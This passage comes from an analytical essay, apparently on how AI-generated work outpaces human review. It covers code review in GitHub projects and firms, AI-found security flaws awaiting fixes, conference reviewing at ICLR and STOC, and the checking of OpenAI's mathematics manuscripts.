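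The interviews suggest that AI makes each change take longer to review, which counts of pull requests don't measure. Reviewers used to relax when a change came from a colleague who usually wrote sound code. Now they often can't tell how much of it the colleague wrote or even read, so they can't use the author's record to sort changes quickly by risk. One developer said every change needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". Programmers can't always help reviewers understand a change, either. Of those surveyed, 49% said it had become more common for them to be unable to explain a change, and 26% said it had become less common.

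Bodkin and colleagues examined AI research projects on GitHub from early 2024 to mid-2026. By the end of that period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Reviewers looked at about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as at the start, but wrote about half as many comments per line of code as before. If the increase in code and the drop in comments per line both hold for a typical project, reviewers wrote about 40% more comments in total, spread over nearly three times as much code.

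A manager who tracked only the share of pull requests reviewed would have seen no change at these projects, at least among ordinary contributors. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from accounts that use automation to submit them in bulk. The review rate for pull requests with signs of AI was about 8 percentage points lower than for the rest, but this gap vanished when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific accounts seem to explain it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also reports that agents' pull requests in public projects are less likely to be reviewed than people's, although the unreviewed share has been falling steadily.

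Reviewers may leave fewer comments without missing more faults. AI-written code may have fewer of the small flaws they used to point out, and an AI reviewer may already have dealt with those. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers said they now focus more on design and purpose than on details.

It is also unclear how far AI agents are responsible for changes in code review. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents came into use there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the change was similar in projects without agents. Awan concludes that it reflects a wider trend in software development. That could be right, but developers in the comparison projects may have been using AI without leaving a trace, in which case the comparison would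 hide an effect that AI had on both groups. Demirer and colleagues went back a year to avoid this problem.

### Handing reviews to AI

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that they reached the target in the tenth month. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. The additional pull requests were also larger than earlier ones.

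The load on each reviewer doubled. Within months of the order, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. This company fits the case of growing output and fixed reviewers better than Chen and Stratton's firms do, and the share of its work that people reviewed fell. Engineers reportedly reversed merged changes at the same rate as before, which suggests that obvious failures did not rise sharply. However, reversals within a few months are a poor measure of faults that take longer to appear.

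Meta also gave up some human review, but it chose which changes to exempt by letting RADAR merge low-risk ones. At the company that He et al. describe, human review coverage shrank because reviewers were overloaded.

If AI review relieves the shortage, developers who use more of it should find it easier to keep up. Newman and colleagues found no such association with any of four measures of how much AI review each developer used or encountered. Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't, probably because people with the heaviest loads have the most reason to try it. This correlation can't show that AI review is useless. Of the developers who used it, 78% said it had made their reviews better and 68% said it had made them faster. Each review may well have become quicker while the number of reviews grew enough to outweigh the time saved.

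The developers thought reducing what reaches the reviewer helped more. They favoured requiring programmers to do a round of AI review before submitting anything, and wanted companies to write down the unwritten rules that AI systems keep breaking. Both measures take programmers' time, but they have some to spare now that they write less code by hand.

### Security flaws waiting for a fix

AI systems can also find faults faster than people can repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that AI has found in widely used software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been sent to the software's maintainers. On those figures, maintainers have fixed about 4% of them.

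AI labour used to check existing software for flaws adds no new software, so it can't create failures in the way that extra code can. The maintainers' time stays roughly fixed, however, and they have to confirm that a reported flaw is real, judge whether a patch breaks anything else, and publish a new version. An AI system can write the patch, but the maintainers still have to review it.

Suppose maintainers can fix 200 flaws a month and one flaw in 20 is critical. If they can tell which flaws are critical, they can fix all 50 critical flaws and 150 others with 1,000 reports, and 200 critical flaws with 4,000 reports. Reports beyond 4,000 don't increase the number fixed. If they can't tell and choose at random, they fix about 10 critical flaws a month however many reports arrive. The returns to finding more flaws therefore depend on how well someone ranks them, as the returns to extra inspections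 did in Gujarat.

The 4% may understate the maintainers' progress, since some reports could be recent and the ledger can lag behind repairs. But even an accurate backlog would be hard to interpret. Finding 4,866 flaws shows that users had less reason to trust the software than they thought, but the flaws become more dangerous only if attackers find them too, which is more likely now that attackers can also use AI.

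### Conferences and mathematics

Scientific conferences, unlike software teams, have to announce their decisions by a fixed date. Gan, whose formula for the checked share appeared earlier, also looked at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The number of reviews per paper held steady, but the reviews became shorter and the reviewers less confident in their judgements.

Length is a crude measure of a review's quality, since a short review can identify a fatal error. The fall in reviewers' confidence is probably more informative. A conference that needs more reviewers will eventually recruit people who know less about the papers they receive and so have good reason to be less sure. In Ricardo's terms, the conference has moved to the extensive margin. The number of reviews per paper does not capture this change.

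STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has tried to control what people submit. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work.

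The last two conferences each drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. The limit of five papers per author may have kept that number down, but it restricts only the most prolific authors. Someone who used to submit one paper can now submit three. If the reviewers' total hours stayed the same, each paper would get slightly less than half the time it used to.

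Requiring a video may be the more useful rule. Making one takes the author some time for every paper, as Naito's waiting requirement for patent offices would, and is difficult to do convincingly without understanding the proof. Reviewers can also watch it quickly before they start on the proof. But an author can understand a proof well and still miss a mistake in it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, without needing a committee's approval. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that it withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. That count covers only manuscripts in which someone had found an error after one day, so it is little evidence of how many contain one.

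The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. For those 325 or so, people need only confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. The remaining 400 need a mathematician to read the argument. If each took 20 hours, reading all 400 would take 8,000 hours, or four people working for a year. Few people are expert enough to referee any one of them.

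Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A low success rate makes an imperfect check more dangerous, as it did for repeated attempts at one task. If 1% of the failures on the other 3,600 problems had looked like successes, there would have been about 36 false results. A machine-checked proof removes that risk, so there is a strong reason to ask for proof code with every manuscript. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of checking, whereas most of the code in the studies above has no formal statement to check it against.

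### What gives way, and why

| Case | What gave way | What held, as far as anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in Chen and Stratton's data | Speed of approval | Bug reports per developer |
| Company in He and colleagues' study | Share of changes that people review | Rate of reversed changes |
| Company in Newman and colleagues' survey | Depth, by reviewers' own account | Share of wanted reviews that took place |
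| AI research projects on GitHub | Comments per line | Share of non-AI changes with a review |
| Maintainers of software with known flaws | Speed of repair | – |
| ICLR | Length of reviews and reviewers' confidence | Reviews per paper |
| STOC | Free admission | – |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Expert review before publication | Certainty about the proofs a machine has checked |

The rules of each institution largely explain the differences. If a change needs a reviewer's approval before use and has no deadline, it waits. A conference with a fixed date and a fixed number of reviews per paper can't delay or skip papers, so its reviewers do less on each one unless it restricts submissions. Where anyone can publish without approval, work is checked after it comes out, if at all.

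The amount of growth matters too. The clearest evidence that quality held comes from the firms Chen and Stratton studied, where pull requests rose by about a third and review labour rose slightly more. People reviewed a smaller share of the work where the load on each reviewer doubled. No study has yet followed a company through growth as fast as Anthropic's and measured what its reviewers missed.

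Delay is also easier to see than the other losses. Programmers complain when their changes sit in a queue, and managers can estimate what the wait costs. People rarely complain that a review was too shallow, especially if it approved their own work. A company under pressure to ship will therefore tend to speed up reviews by making them shallower, and its usual metrics, such as time to approval and the share of changes reviewed, will look better as a result.
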